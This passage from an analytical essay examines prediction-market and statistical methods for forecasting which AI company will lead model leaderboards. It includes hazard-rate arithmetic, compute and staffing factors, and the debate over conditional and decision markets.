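The offer price and the first closing price, each combined with two share counts, give four possible valuations, each in a different range. The favourite wins only if the contract uses the offer price and the larger share count, and even then the valuation is right at the edge of its range. A trader could have predicted demand for the shares perfectly and still lost by misreading the contract's definition of valuation.

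The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected top AI companies to be worth $20 million per employee by the end of 2030, up from $14.2 million in late 2025. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September, which works out to roughly $308 million per employee at CNA's valuation. The two figures aren't directly comparable because the panel's covers a group of companies. Even a correct forecast for the group wouldn't show which company has the best model.

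### Why the favourites differ

| Question | Favourite | Forecast or value | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model on Arena at the end of November (Polymarket) | Google | 97.25% | 24 November 2026 |
| Best AI systems at the end of 2026 (FutureSearch) | Anthropic | No probability | Early 2026 |
| First to develop AGI (Metaculus) | Alphabet | 33.1% | June 2026 |
| Announces AGI before 2027 (Manifold) | OpenAI | 12% | March 2026 |
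| More valuable, Anthropic or OpenAI (CNA, Parekh) | Anthropic | $1.63 trillion against $1.25 trillion | 3 December 2026 |

Some of these answers differ because the Metaculus and Manifold figures are from before Google retook the lead on Arena. But even forecasts made on the same day could differ. Someone might expect Google to please the most Arena voters this month, OpenAI to be the first to claim AGI and Anthropic to earn the most money, all without contradicting themselves.

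These numbers aren't interchangeable. Alphabet's 33.1% chance of being first to AGI, for example, isn't its chance of leading Arena in a given month. The Arena contracts run to the end of 2026 and the AGI forecasts are centred on about 2030, but none of these panels, platforms or scenarios includes a current probability for which company will lead at the end of 2027 or 2028.

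## What drives the probabilities

A company usually loses first place because a rival releases a better model, so its chance of still leading at a later date depends on how often rivals release models and how good those models are. A short formula combines the two. The estimates below are simple arithmetic on public results, not published forecasts.

### A model of losing the lead

The overtaking rate, h, is the chance per month that the current leader loses first place. It adds up the threat from each rival:

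h = Σ (a rival's releases per month × chance that one of its releases takes first place)

Suppose two rivals each release a model every two months, and each release has a 10% chance of taking the lead. Then h is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.1 per month. If h stays constant, the leader has the same chance of surviving every short stretch of time, and multiplying those chances gives

P(leader keeps first place for t months) = e^(−h·t)

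If h is 0.1, the leader has a 90% chance of staying ahead for a month, 74% for three months and 30% for a year.

On 14 August 2026, Kalshi's year-end market had Claude at 66.2%, according to Lance!. A forecaster that day knew the winners of the twelve monthly contracts from August 2025 to July 2026. The winning company had changed once, from Google to Anthropic in February, so it had stayed the same in 10 of 11 steps:

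h = −ln(10/11) ≈ 0.095 per month

About 4.5 months remained until 31 December:

P(Anthropic keeps first place) = e^(−0.095 × 4.5) ≈ 65%

This is almost exactly Kalshi's price. The match may be a coincidence, but someone who knew only the list of past winners could have reached about the same figure as the traders.

The formula also implies that a release rarely changes the leader. Amar Ujala counted 44 major models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta in 2026, or about one per company per month. If Anthropic's three rivals together released about three models a month, an h of 0.095 means each release had about a 3% chance of taking first place and keeping it until the end of the month. Many of these were small, cheap models that were never likely to lead.

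In the six weeks to 18 November, the four companies released models at about twice their average pace for the year. That pace would double h only if the extra models were as strong as the earlier ones. A company that splits the same progress into twice as many releases has a smaller chance with each.

### How little one change can show

The estimate of h is based on a single change of leader. Its 95% interval runs from 0.0023 per month, the rate at which 11 months would have a 2.5% chance of containing at least one change, to 0.51 per month, the rate at which they would have a 2.5% chance of containing no more than one. These rates put Anthropic's chance of holding the lead for 4.5 months anywhere between 10% and 99%. Even an 80% interval runs from 20% to 96%. The monthly record is therefore consistent with Kalshi's 66.2%, but also with 40% or 85%.

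A forecaster can also average the holding chance over all the plausible rates. The answer then depends on what they assumed before seeing any results. Three common starting assumptions give 50%, 60% and 71%.

The formula also answers a slightly different question from the contract's. It gives the chance that Anthropic never loses first place, while the contract pays if Anthropic is first on 31 December, even if it lost the lead in between. If two companies compete and each overtakes the other at rate h, then

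P(today's leader is first after t months) = 1/2 + 1/2 × e^(−2h·t)

For the August example, this gives 71%. With three equally strong companies, the lead can also pass between the other two, and the formula becomes

P(today's leader is first after t months) = 1/3 + 2/3 × e^(−1.5h·t)

which gives 68%. The possibility of regaining the lead is therefore worth about three to six percentage points over this period.

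It matters much more over longer periods. Under the three-company formula, today's leader has a 36% chance of leading in two years, barely above the one-in-three chance of a company picked at random.

Google took first place in October. By the original estimate, Anthropic had a 21% chance of losing the lead by the end of that month, so the change was no great surprise and is only weak evidence about whether the August price was too high. Counting it makes two changes in 14 steps, which raises h to 0.154 and lowers the chance of holding a lead for 4.5 months from 65% to 50%. At the new rate, on 4 December Google would have had about an 87% chance of keeping first place through the last 27 days of the year.

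### Faster turnover on the capability index

The lead changes more often on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI lists each record-setting model with its release date. OpenAI's GPT-5 was first at the end of August 2025. GPT-5 Pro took the lead in October, followed by Google's Gemini 3 Pro in November and GPT-5.2 Pro in December. GPT-5.3 Codex took it in February 2026, followed by GPT-5.4 Pro in March, GPT-5.5 Pro in April and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June. By the end of July, the top model had changed seven times, but the leading company had changed only three times.

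| | Changes in 11 monthly steps | h per month | Chance of holding for 4.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena, company | 1 | 0.095 | 65% |
| Arena, model | 4 | 0.45 | 13% |
| ECI, company | 3 | 0.32 | 24% |
| ECI, model | 7 | 1.01 | 1% |

The row for Arena models uses Kalshi's results. It counts the plain and "thinking" versions of Claude Opus 4.6 as different models, and it assumes that July's unlisted winner had not held first place before.

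Companies keep the lead longer than models do because a company's new model often overtakes its own leading model. In four of the seven changes on Epoch's index, an OpenAI model passed another OpenAI model, which raised the score rivals had to beat. A leader that releases often therefore lowers h, even though the formula counts only rivals' releases.

The two measures also had different leaders. OpenAI was first on the index at nine of the twelve month-ends. On Arena, Google and Anthropic won six months each and OpenAI won none. A forecaster can't estimate how long a company will lead on one measure from how long it has led on the other.

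Small differences in score affect these counts. In an earlier edition of the index, which Epoch AI used to compare the lengths of leads, GPT-5.5 Pro was still ahead of Fable 5 by 161.29 to 161.00. Without the June change, the lead changes company only twice, and the chance of holding the lead for 4.5 months rises from 24% to 41%. Epoch AI counts any increase as a new record, and GPT-5 Pro set one with an increase of 0.29 points.

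The same data cast doubt on the assumption that h is constant. From February 2024, 17 models held first place, and the median and average leads were both about seven weeks. If leaders lost their place at a constant rate, there would be many short leads and a few very long ones, and the median would be only about five weeks. The longest lead in this period was 98 days. Sixteen completed leads are too few to be sure, but a model that has just taken first place may be safer than one that has held it for three months, probably because developers release new models at fairly regular intervals.

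### Release dates

A forecaster can improve on an average rate by checking which rivals are about to release a model. In November, the three largest American developers released new flagships within ten days, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). Claude Fable 5.2 came out on the 9th, Gemini 4 Carbon (previously limited to selected users) on the 10th and GPT-6.2 Astra on the 17th. Alibaba released Qwen4-Max on the 16th, and Google added Gemini 4 Neon on the 18th.

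PYMNTS reported that Fable 5.2 took first place from Carbon on the Artificial Analysis index. It did not do so on Arena's text board, so a forecaster needs a separate h for each measure.

Some traders bet on the release dates themselves. On 14 August, Lance! found these Kalshi prices for Google's Gemini 3.5 Pro:

| Released before | Price |
|---|---|
| 16 August | 1% |
| 21 August | 6% |
| End of August | 27% |

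Subtracting each price from the next gives the chance for each stretch of time, which is 5% for 16 to 20 August and 21% for the rest of the month. A forecaster can use these figures to estimate the chance that the model would win August for Google:

P(the model wins the month) = P(released in time) × P(Arena scores it in time, if released) × P(it takes first place, if scored)

If, for illustration, the second chance is 60% and the third is 30%, the result is 0.27 × 0.6 × 0.3, or about 5%. The second chance is lower for a release late in the month, because Arena may take weeks to score the model.

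Release contracts depend on a product's name. Google released its next flagship in October as Gemini 4 Argon, so a trader who correctly expected a big advance from Google could still have lost on the contract for Gemini 3.5 Pro.

Kalshi also has a contract on whether Anthropic will release Mythos, a restricted model, to the public before 2027. In mid-August, traders put the chance at about 17%. They had traded about $1.9 million on the question, far more than the nearly $490,000 on Gemini 3.5 Pro. Mythos 5.2 was still restricted in November. If a rival withholds a model for safety or a government blocks it, h falls. If the leader's new model is withheld or blocked, its older one has to stay ahead for longer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic, which he runs, has many times given up "substantial chunks" of its commercial lead for its mission.

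In early December, Anthropic and OpenAI were both only a few weeks past a flagship release. That probably made h somewhat lower than usual for the rest of the month, but not zero, since OpenAI had released GPT-5.4 Pro 28 days after GPT-5.3 Codex. A model already released could also join the text board. DeFi Rate reports that GPT-6.2 Astra joined Arena's separate Coding Index on 19 November, but that listing doesn't indicate its text score.

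Plans for the next generation of models affect later contracts. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic has put off pretraining its next model until at least January. Fable 5.2's training data ends in June 2026, about five months before its release. If the next model takes a similar time, it will come out around the middle of 2027, so the delay can't affect the December contract.

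### Computing power and money

Developers need computing power to train models, run experiments and serve customers. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026). Only 27% of that went on serving paying customers, according to Világgazdaság's *Fordulóponthoz érkezett a mesterséges intelligencia?* (2026). The remaining 73%, or about $6.5 billion, went on training, research, free users and other costs.

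Leading can help a company pay to train its next model, because a good model attracts paying customers. In the second quarter, Anthropic's revenue rose 1,368% from a year earlier, while its computing costs rose 300%. The company also made its first operating profit, of almost $1 billion.

The time it takes to build data centres limits Anthropic more immediately than money does. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion, but money raised today may not add much computing power for months. Anthropic has also agreed to spend several times that amount in future years, which it can do only if its revenue keeps growing or investors provide more.

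In one of its largest agreements, Anthropic will pay a competitor, Grok maker SpaceXAI, up to $120.5 billion for computing power into 2029, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). The monthly bill will be about $3.1 billion once all the capacity is available, which Anthropic expects in December. Six months at that price would cost twice as much as all the computing power Anthropic used in the first half of 2026. The new capacity comes too late to matter much for the 2026 contracts, but it could matter a great deal for those in 2027.

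Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell Anthropic computing power, resell Claude and compete with Anthropic. Amazon and Google have also invested in the company. Anthropic's success therefore brings Google money that it can spend on Gemini. A supplier short of capacity might also give its own models priority, though there is no known case of this.

Borrowing conditions also seem to favour Google. Világgazdaság reports that AI-related borrowing has passed $500 billion this year and that bond investors now distinguish more sharply between companies with steady income and those that depend on outside money. Over three months, the extra interest that investors demand rose by 5.57 percentage points for CoreWeave and 1.78 for Oracle, two companies that rent out data centres. Google has a large search and advertising business, while OpenAI, according to a report by The Information cited in Világgazdaság,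 may spend up to $45 billion more than it takes in this year. A credit shortage would therefore probably affect OpenAI sooner than Google.

But more computing power doesn't guarantee a better model. In the data behind its comparison of leads, Epoch AI estimates that xAI trained Grok 4 with about 5 × 10^26 arithmetic operations and OpenAI trained GPT-5 with about 6.6 × 10^25, though it labels both estimates speculative. By those estimates, Grok 4 used more than seven times as much computing power, but it scored 147, against 150 for GPT-5, which came out a month later. In an early 2026 comparison, FutureSearch ranked Anthropic last of five companies for computing power, but Anthropic then won eight months in a row on Arena.

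The companies with the most computing power therefore have an advantage, and the current leader may not be one of them. The advantage takes effect slowly. A company short of computing power may still lead next month with a model it has already trained, but it will find it harder to stay in front for two years.

### Research staff

Developers don't publish how many people work on frontier models, so there is little public evidence on how staffing affects the odds. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) gives the clearest recent figure. Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical employees from pretraining, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and inference (running finished models) to projects that include alignment (making models behave as intended). That is about 2% of the roughly 5,300 people the company had in September. The share of its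 frontier researchers must be higher, but it isn't public.

Amodei argues that responsible practices help a company recruit. He says many people joined Anthropic because of a safety practice. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down why, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. If he is right, a safety policy can attract researchers and so partly make up for the time it takes, but only until rivals copy it. He gives no figures, and he has an interest in presenting his company this way.

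A leading company can usually offer researchers more computing power and a share in its success, which probably gives it some advantage in hiring and keeping them. But researchers who leave take their knowledge with them. Anthropic's listing made nearly all its employees millionaires, according to TRT Haber, and some may now feel freer to move or start their own companies.

### How methods spread

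Followers benefit from the leader's work because they can read published research, study open models and hire people who know what worked. Once the leader has achieved a result, followers also know it is possible, which saves them from spending money on some dead ends.

Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates how much this is worth. Using data on capability and training, it finds that developers need about six times less computing power each year to reach the same level:

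computing power needed after t months = original amount / 6^(t/12)

A follower that matches a model four months later would need about 45% less computing power than the leader did. After a year, it would need 83% less.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro came out 260 days after GPT-5 and had nearly the same score on Epoch's index, 149.7 against 150. Its training took an estimated 9.7 × 10^24 operations, about 6.8 times fewer than GPT-5's. The sixfold yearly trend predicts a reduction of about 3.6 times over that period, so DeepSeek seems to have done considerably better than average, if the rough estimate for GPT-5 is right.

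Cheaper training makes it easier to match an old model, but the leader can use the same improvements to build a new one. As methods spread, followers get closer to the leader but don't necessarily overtake it. To do that, a follower also needs an advantage over the leader, such as more computing power, a better idea or an earlier release date. When the gap is only a few weeks, a small advantage can be enough. That may be why OpenAI, Google and Anthropic replace one another so often, while companies that are several months behind almost never take first place.

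The leader also affects how fast the others move. Amodei says being ahead gives Anthropic more influence over its rivals' safety practices but also accelerates the whole field.

### Chinese and open-weight models

Epoch AI's scores can measure how far behind Chinese developers are. Each model below had the highest score of any Chinese model at its release. Its lag is how much earlier an American model first scored at least as high.

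| Chinese model | Release | ECI | First American model at that level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 139.7 | o1 | 34 days |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 146.1 | o3 | 204 days |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148.2 | GPT-5 | 173 days |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 150.9 | Gemini 3 Pro | 140 days |
| Qwen3.7-Max | May 2026 | 153.6 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 159 days |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 157.3 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 133 days |

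The lag was about a month for DeepSeek-R1, rose to nearly seven months for Kimi K2 Thinking, and has since fallen to four to five months. Most of these models are open-weight, so the figures also give a reasonable estimate of how far open models lag, though Qwen3.7-Max is proprietary.

The figures are less precise than they look. Epoch AI's 90% interval for Kimi K3 runs from 154.7 to 159.7, which is 2.5 points either side of the midpoint, or about two months at 14 points a year. Estimates of the gap can also differ widely between indexes. Raschka uses an Artificial Analysis index and puts the gap at 130 days for DeepSeek-R1, almost four times the 34 days here. His estimate for the newer Kimi K3.1 Pro is 64 days, which may mean that the gap has narrowed since July or may just reflect the choice of index.

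When Kimi K3 came out, it was about five points below Claude Fable 5 on Epoch's index. No new record has raised the index's top score by that much since OpenAI's o1 in December 2024. If American developers keep improving at their current pace, a Chinese developer would need an unusually large advance to take first place, so Chinese models add very little to h for now.

In an essay on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic argues that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power but that Chinese developers' models are not far behind. It credits the lead in computing power partly to American restrictions on chip exports. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and supports the restrictions, so it isn't neutral, but Epoch's scores fit its claim that Chinese models are not far behind.

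A customer may also be happy with a cheap model that is four months behind the best one, but a prediction-market contract on which company ranks first pays nothing for a close second.

### AI that speeds up AI research

Most of these forces help followers catch up, but AI-assisted research could widen a small lead if a better model helps its developer do research faster.

According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's prospectus presents "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, as the core of its business plan. The prospectus warns that the company will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this.

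Whether a lead grows depends on how much it speeds up research and how fast rivals catch up by other means. In a very simple model,

growth of the lead per year = (a − d) × size of the lead

Here a is the extra progress per year from each point of lead, and d is the continuous annual rate at which rivals would otherwise close the lead. The lead grows if a is larger than d and shrinks if a is smaller than d.

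Suppose rivals would close half of any lead in six months, which makes d about 1.4. A two-point lead on Epoch's index would then shrink at about 2.8 points a year. Frontier models gain about 14 points a year, so a leader would need to do research about 20% faster than its rivals to keep that lead. The six-month figure is an assumption, and nobody outside the companies knows how much a two-point lead speeds up a company's research.

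That speed advantage may be small as long as developers sell their best models, because a rival's engineers can use many of the same public tools for coding and research. A company gains more from a strong model that only its own researchers can use, and OpenAI has at least one such model. The leaderboards might therefore show a close race while one company was pulling ahead internally.

The public evidence on whether AI is speeding up research is mixed. Parekh calculates that the log-perplexity of OpenAI's base models fell about five times as much in 2026 as in the previous three years together. AI could have caused this by speeding up research, but more computing power or better data could have the same effect. Epoch AI found steady growth of 14 points a year on its index from September 2024 to the summer of 2026, and GPT-6 Astra's score of 166 in September was close to that trend.

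OpenAI and Anthropic were level on Epoch's index in late November, which suggests that no company had yet begun a self-reinforcing lead, unless one was withholding its best models. A forecaster can therefore mostly ignore this effect for the end of 2026. It is much harder to ignore for 2028, because even a small yearly advantage would have time to compound. If it did, the 36% chance that the three-company formula gives today's leader would be too low.

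## How to estimate the effect of an event that has not happened

Forecasters have three main ways to estimate how a slowdown or a new law would change who leads. They can weigh several possible futures, use contracts that count only if a stated condition is met, or watch how existing prices move when news comes out.

### Weighting scenarios

Scenario weighting divides the future into cases that don't overlap and then averages over them:

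P(A leads) = Σ P(scenario) × P(A leads in that scenario)

The numbers below are invented to show the arithmetic. Company A leads today, and the question is whether it will lead in a year.

| Scenario | Chance of the scenario | Chance that A leads in it | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | 70% | 50% | 35% |
| A alone slows down | 20% | 30% | 6% |
| All the top developers slow down together | 10% | 80% | 8% |
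| Total | 100% | – | 49% |

The total of 49% is almost the same as the 50% for no slowdown, because the effects of the two kinds of slowdown on A's chances nearly cancel out. News that A had paused alone would still cut the forecast by 19 points, from 49% to 30%.

Changing the probability of a scenario has a much smaller effect. If a forecaster moves ten percentage points from "no slowdown" to "A alone slows down", A's overall chance of leading falls by 0.1 × (50 − 30), or two points. Two people can therefore disagree a lot about whether a slowdown is coming and still give nearly the same forecast of who will lead.

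Each scenario has to be specific enough for a single estimate of its effect. A pause by one of A's rivals would help A, so it shouldn't share a row with a pause by A. The table leaves out rivals' pauses for simplicity.

In early 2026, prediction markets gave the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a "supply chain risk" a 28% chance of surviving in court. Scott Alexander's *Mantic Monday* (2026) points out that the label could mean two things. Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, had said that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. That could have cut the company off from data centres owned by Amazon and Microsoft and ended its time at the frontier. Anthropic said the label covered only work done on Pentagon contracts, and Alexander estimated that the company would then lose roughly 10% of its business. A forecaster would need a separate row for each reading.

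The method keeps a forecast consistent, but the forecaster still has to get the numbers in the third column from somewhere.

### Contracts with a condition

The economist Robin Hanson proposed getting such numbers from traders. In *Policy Markets* (1996), he imagined four assets tied to that year's US presidential election, one for each combination of Clinton winning or losing and the country going to war or not. Each would pay $1 if its combination came true. The prices would show how likely traders thought war was under each result.

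The same design would work for AI leadership. These invented prices match the scenario table:

| | A leads | A doesn't lead | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pauses alone | 6¢ | 14¢ | 20¢ |
| A doesn't pause alone | 43¢ | 37¢ | 80¢ |

P(A leads, given that it pauses alone) = 6/20 = 30%

P(A leads, given that it doesn't) = 43/80 ≈ 54%

An exchange can also sell a contract on A leading and refund everyone if A doesn't pause. Dynomight's *Prediction market does not imply causation* describes a bet of this kind on whether carbon emissions will rise if a treaty becomes law. Forecasting sites that don't use money can ask who will lead if A pauses and who will lead if it doesn't, then score only the question whose condition came true.

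Conditional markets have existed since at least 1996, when the Iowa Electronic Markets let people bet on each party's share of the presidential vote under different Republican nominees. Berg and Rietz (2003), in *Prediction Markets as Decision Support Systems*, argue that Republicans could have used those prices to judge Bob Dole as a candidate.

Hanson later proposed using conditional prices to make decisions. In a decision market, people compare the prices for each option and choose the one with the best forecast. He calls a government run on this principle futarchy. Voters and their representatives would decide what they want, and markets would estimate which policy would achieve it.

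### Why the difference may not be the effect

In the example, A's chance of leading is 30% if it pauses and 54% if it doesn't. The pause itself could account for much less than the 24-point difference, because a company is more likely to pause after a serious incident with one of its own models, and the incident may hurt its chances whether it pauses or not.

These numbers, also invented, produce the same prices:

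| | Chance | Chance that A pauses | A leads if it pauses | A leads if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident at A | 20% | 80% | 25% | 30% |
| No incident | 80% | 5% | 50% | 55% |

Pausing costs A five points in both rows. But 16 of the 20 percentage points of probability on a pause come from the first row, so

P(A leads, given a pause) = (0.16 × 25% + 0.04 × 50%) / 0.20 = 30%

P(A leads, given no pause) = (0.04 × 30% + 0.76 × 55%) / 0.80 ≈ 54%

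Most of the 24-point difference is due to the incident. To find the effect of the pause alone, the forecaster has to give the two rows the same weights in both cases:

P(A leads, if someone makes it pause) = 0.2 × 25% + 0.8 × 50% = 45%

P(A leads, if someone stops it from pausing) = 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 55% = 50%

Statisticians write the first kind of probability as P(leads | pause) and the second as P(leads | do(pause)). Someone who knows only that A has paused should use 30%, because the pause is also evidence of an incident, while someone who already knows about the incident should use 25%. A manager deciding whether to pause, or a regulator considering ordering a pause for reasons unrelated to any incident, should use the five-point effect.

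### The dispute over decision markets

Anders_H's *Prediction Markets are Confounded* (2015) made this objection in general terms. The blogger Dynomight revived it in June 2025 in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, with the example of Tesla's board firing Elon Musk. Traders might think a new chief executive would do slightly better than Musk and still expect a lower share price if he is fired, because the firing could be a sign that the board's chair hates Musk and will harm the company in other ways.

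Letting the market make the decision doesn't remove the problem. Dynomight imagines two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B is a trick coin, with a 59% chance that it always lands heads and a 41% chance that it always lands tails. When the market closes, the organiser flips the coin whose contract has the higher price, pays $1 if it lands heads, and refunds everyone who bet on the other coin.

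Coin A is more likely to land heads, but traders should pay more for coin B if they expect its bias to be revealed before the market closes. If B always lands heads, its price will rise, the organiser will flip it and the buyers will get $1. If it always lands tails, its price will collapse, the organiser won't flip it and the buyers will get their money back. Any price below $1 is therefore a good deal, because buyers profit if B always lands heads and lose nothing if it always lands tails.

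Manifold user Bolton Bailey set up this market and promised to reveal the truth about coin B a day before it closed. Traders bid coin B up to about 90%, according to Manifold's newsletter, *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*.

Dynomight also offers a proof that no change to the payouts can fix this as long as the exchange cancels bets below some price. Two traders may agree about everything that happens when the bet goes ahead but disagree about what would have happened in the cases where it is cancelled. They expect the same payouts, so they will bid the same amount despite this disagreement.

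Hanson accepts that the coin prices are biased. In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, he attributes the bias to information that comes out after traders set a price but before someone makes the decision. If nothing new can come out in that interval, the bias disappears. Dynomight concedes that prices in Bailey's test were right at the close, but describes a version that may close on any day without warning, so the bias lasts to the end. Hanson would split that version into daily decisions, each with "wait" as an option.

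A commenter on Dynomight's post argues that buyers can count on a refund only while an option is unlikely to be chosen, so the bias should shrink for options that are close to winning. A decision market might then pick the right option even though its prices for unlikely options are wrong.

The newsletter partly supports Hanson, on the grounds that the coin test depends on artificial conditions, such as a secret that comes out just before the deadline. For AI leadership, though, that order of events is normal. Traders set prices, a company learns that one of its models has misbehaved, and only then the company decides whether to pause. Dynomight's objection therefore applies fully to contracts on pauses, whether or not it is a good argument against futarchy as a form of government.

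### Remedies

Hanson's *Decision Selection Bias* suggests letting people trade in the market if they know what the decision-makers know, and announcing clearly when a decision is about to be made. Both would be hard here, because Polymarket and Kalshi ban insider trading, and a company with a dangerous model may not want to give traders notice before it stops training.

The most reliable remedy is to make some decisions at random, as medical trials do when assigning treatments. A coin toss carries no information about incidents, so the conditional probability then equals the effect. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) explains that always choosing the option with the best forecast doesn't always reward honest forecasters, but a suitable random rule can, even if it usually picks that option.

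*Replication Markets* (2020) describes how to pay traders for forecasting which scientific studies would hold up when repeated, even if the organizers can afford to repeat only a few. They divide the usual payoff by the chance that a study is selected for repetition. If that chance is one in five, a trader gets five times the usual payoff if the study is selected and nothing otherwise, which is the same on average as if every study were repeated.

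Choosing at random sometimes forces the decision-maker to take an option that the market expects to be worse. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) tries to avoid this by scoring forecasters on a related result that people can observe whatever the decision. Hanson would instead limit this problem by randomly rejecting about 5% of the changes that would otherwise go ahead. He says this should give good estimates of what happens without a change, but estimates of what happens with one could still be biased.

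No AI company is known to choose its pauses at random, and a government is unlikely to choose its laws that way, so a more practical fix is to include the incident in the condition. Forecasters could estimate A's chance of leading if it has an incident and pauses, and its chance if it has an incident and doesn't pause. In the example, these estimates would be 25% and 30%, and the five-point difference is the correct estimate of the pause's effect. This works only if the conditions include every important factor that affects both whether A pauses and who leads.

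### What current contracts can show

No known live contract links a slowdown or a law to who leads, so there is no such price to report. Traders have bet on slowdowns and government action only in separate markets:

| Contract | Price | Date in 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic pauses AI training by the end of October (Polymarket) | 40% | 10 October | 24/7 Wall St. |
| Any of four companies pauses for safety reasons before 2027 (Kalshi) | 10% | Early June | ClearMarket |
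| The US government removes public access to another major model in 2026 (Polymarket) | 44% | 4 July | Orrery |

The first price comes from 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026). The second contract, on Kalshi, pays if xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind pauses work on any model for safety reasons, so even a Yes wouldn't show which company had fallen behind. ClearMarket's *Will any major AI company pause research for safety reasons before 2027?* reports only $4 of trading in the contract in a day. The third price comes from Orrery's *US Government removes public access to another major AI model in 2026?*.

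The separate prices of two events can't show how the events are connected. On 13 October, three days after the 40% price for a pause, Polymarket traders gave Anthropic a 23% chance of leading Arena at the end of the month. If they thought a pause would rule out first place, Anthropic's chance without a pause would be 23/60, or 38%. If they thought Anthropic could lead only with a pause, its chance with one would be 23/40, or 58%. The prices are consistent with both views and everything in between.

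A conditional contract might attract little money even if an exchange listed one. Suppose a contract costs 50 cents and is worth 60 cents if a company pauses, but there is an 80% chance that the company won't pause and the contract will be refunded. The expected profit is 0.2 × 10 cents, or two cents. If the money is tied up for a year, that is a 4% return, no better than the savings account in the newsletter's version of this argument, so traders could leave a ten-point error uncorrected for months.

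### Prices before and after the news

An event study compares the price just before a piece of news with the price just after it. It needs no special contract, but the news must be a surprise. If traders already expect the event, part of its effect is in the price:

price change = (1 − chance already expected) × (P(leads | event) − P(leads | no event))

In the invented example, traders gave A's pause a 20% chance, so the change is 0.8 × (30 − 53.75), or −19 points. If they had given it 40%, as they did for Anthropic in October, the price would change by only 60% of the difference. A leak also makes the change at the official announcement smaller, because the price moves beforehand.

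The contract must also be liquid enough that a small order can't move its price. The day before one Polymarket contract ended in spring 2026, it had $957 in open offers and no trades in 24 hours, according to Orrery's *Will any other model be the best AI model on May 1*. With nobody trading, the price could also have stayed the same after important news.

Finally, no other important news should come out at the same time. If a company announces an incident and a pause in one statement, the price reacts to both, and an event study, like a conditional contract, can't separate the effect of the pause from the effect of the incident.

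The Pentagon's action against Anthropic shows how hard it is to isolate the effect of one event. Alexander looked at a contract that tracked the company's expected value at its stock market listing. That value fell from about $550 billion to $475 billion, then returned to $550 billion within a day or two, and he concluded that the action had no effect. But the Claude app rose to first place in Apple's App Store that weekend, apparently because of publicity from the dispute. The publicity may therefore have offset harm from the action.

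The price of a second Polymarket contract, on Anthropic reaching a $500 billion valuation in 2026, fell from 90% to 76% and recovered only to 83%. Suppose that nobody had expected the label and that it would do harm only if it survived in court, which had a 28% chance. The lasting fall of seven points would then imply a fall of 25 points (7/0.28) if the label survived. Anthropic listed at more than twice the $500 billion valuation, but this doesn't show how much the label affected the valuation, because nobody can observe what the valuation would have been without it.

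### Effects that come after the deadline

A price can also stay still because the contract ends before the event would affect the outcome. A training pause, like the delay to Anthropic's next model, may not affect the leaderboard until the date when the delayed model would have come out.

Suppose the leader has an overtaking rate of 0.1 per month, and a pause would double that rate from the sixth month on:

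| | Without the pause | With the pause |
|---|---|---|
| Still first after 1 month | 90% | 90% |
| Still first after 12 months | 30% | 15% |

The pause halves the leader's chance of staying in front for a year, but a contract that ends this month wouldn't move at all.

An event's effect is also hard to see in a price near zero. Orrery's *Will SpaceXAI have the best AI model at the end of August* shows a price of 0 cents for the maker of Grok shortly before the deadline. Bad news couldn't have lowered that price, and good news would have come too late to raise it.

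In early December 2026, the known Arena contracts had less than four weeks left. If their prices don't move after news of a training pause, traders may still expect the same company to be first on 31 December. For 2027, forecasters have to write their own scenarios and estimate each company's chances in each one.

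## How a capability ceiling would change the odds

A capability ceiling is a level that models don't pass. It is technical if developers run out of ways to improve their models, and imposed if a rule forbids them to go further. Either kind would tend to bring followers closer to the leader, although an imposed ceiling restrains only developers that obey it. Forecasters have to check that progress has stopped before they adjust their odds for a ceiling, because scores can also level off when a test becomes too easy for the models.

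### When only the test has stopped

On the curve that Epoch AI fits to benchmark scores, the same difference in capability produces a smaller difference in score as models approach 100%. With the steepness parameter k set to 1, a model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%, and a model one unit better scores 73%. If both models were three units better, they would score 95% and 98%, so the same one-unit difference in capability would produce a gap of 3 points instead of 23.

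*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) notes that programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s. That test has had little room to show further progress since. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Pachocki writes that GPT-4 had largely exhausted the benchmarks of GPT-2's and GPT-3's time. Piper (2025), in *It’s getting harder to measure just how good AI is getting*, argues that progress at that stage becomes harder for casual observers to see but does not slow down.

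A harder test usually shows whether scores have stopped rising because of a limit in the models or in the old test. If new models clearly beat their predecessors on the harder test, only the old test had reached its limit. If several new tests show no improvement from one generation to the next, a technical ceiling becomes a serious possibility. A small gap between two companies doesn't prove either kind of limit, since both companies may be improving quickly at the same rate.

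Users' votes can also stop being useful for comparing models. The blogger Goedecke observes that people can easily tell when an AI is less smart than they are. They probably find it much harder to rank two models that both know more than they do, so Arena scores could bunch together even as the models kept improving at difficult work.

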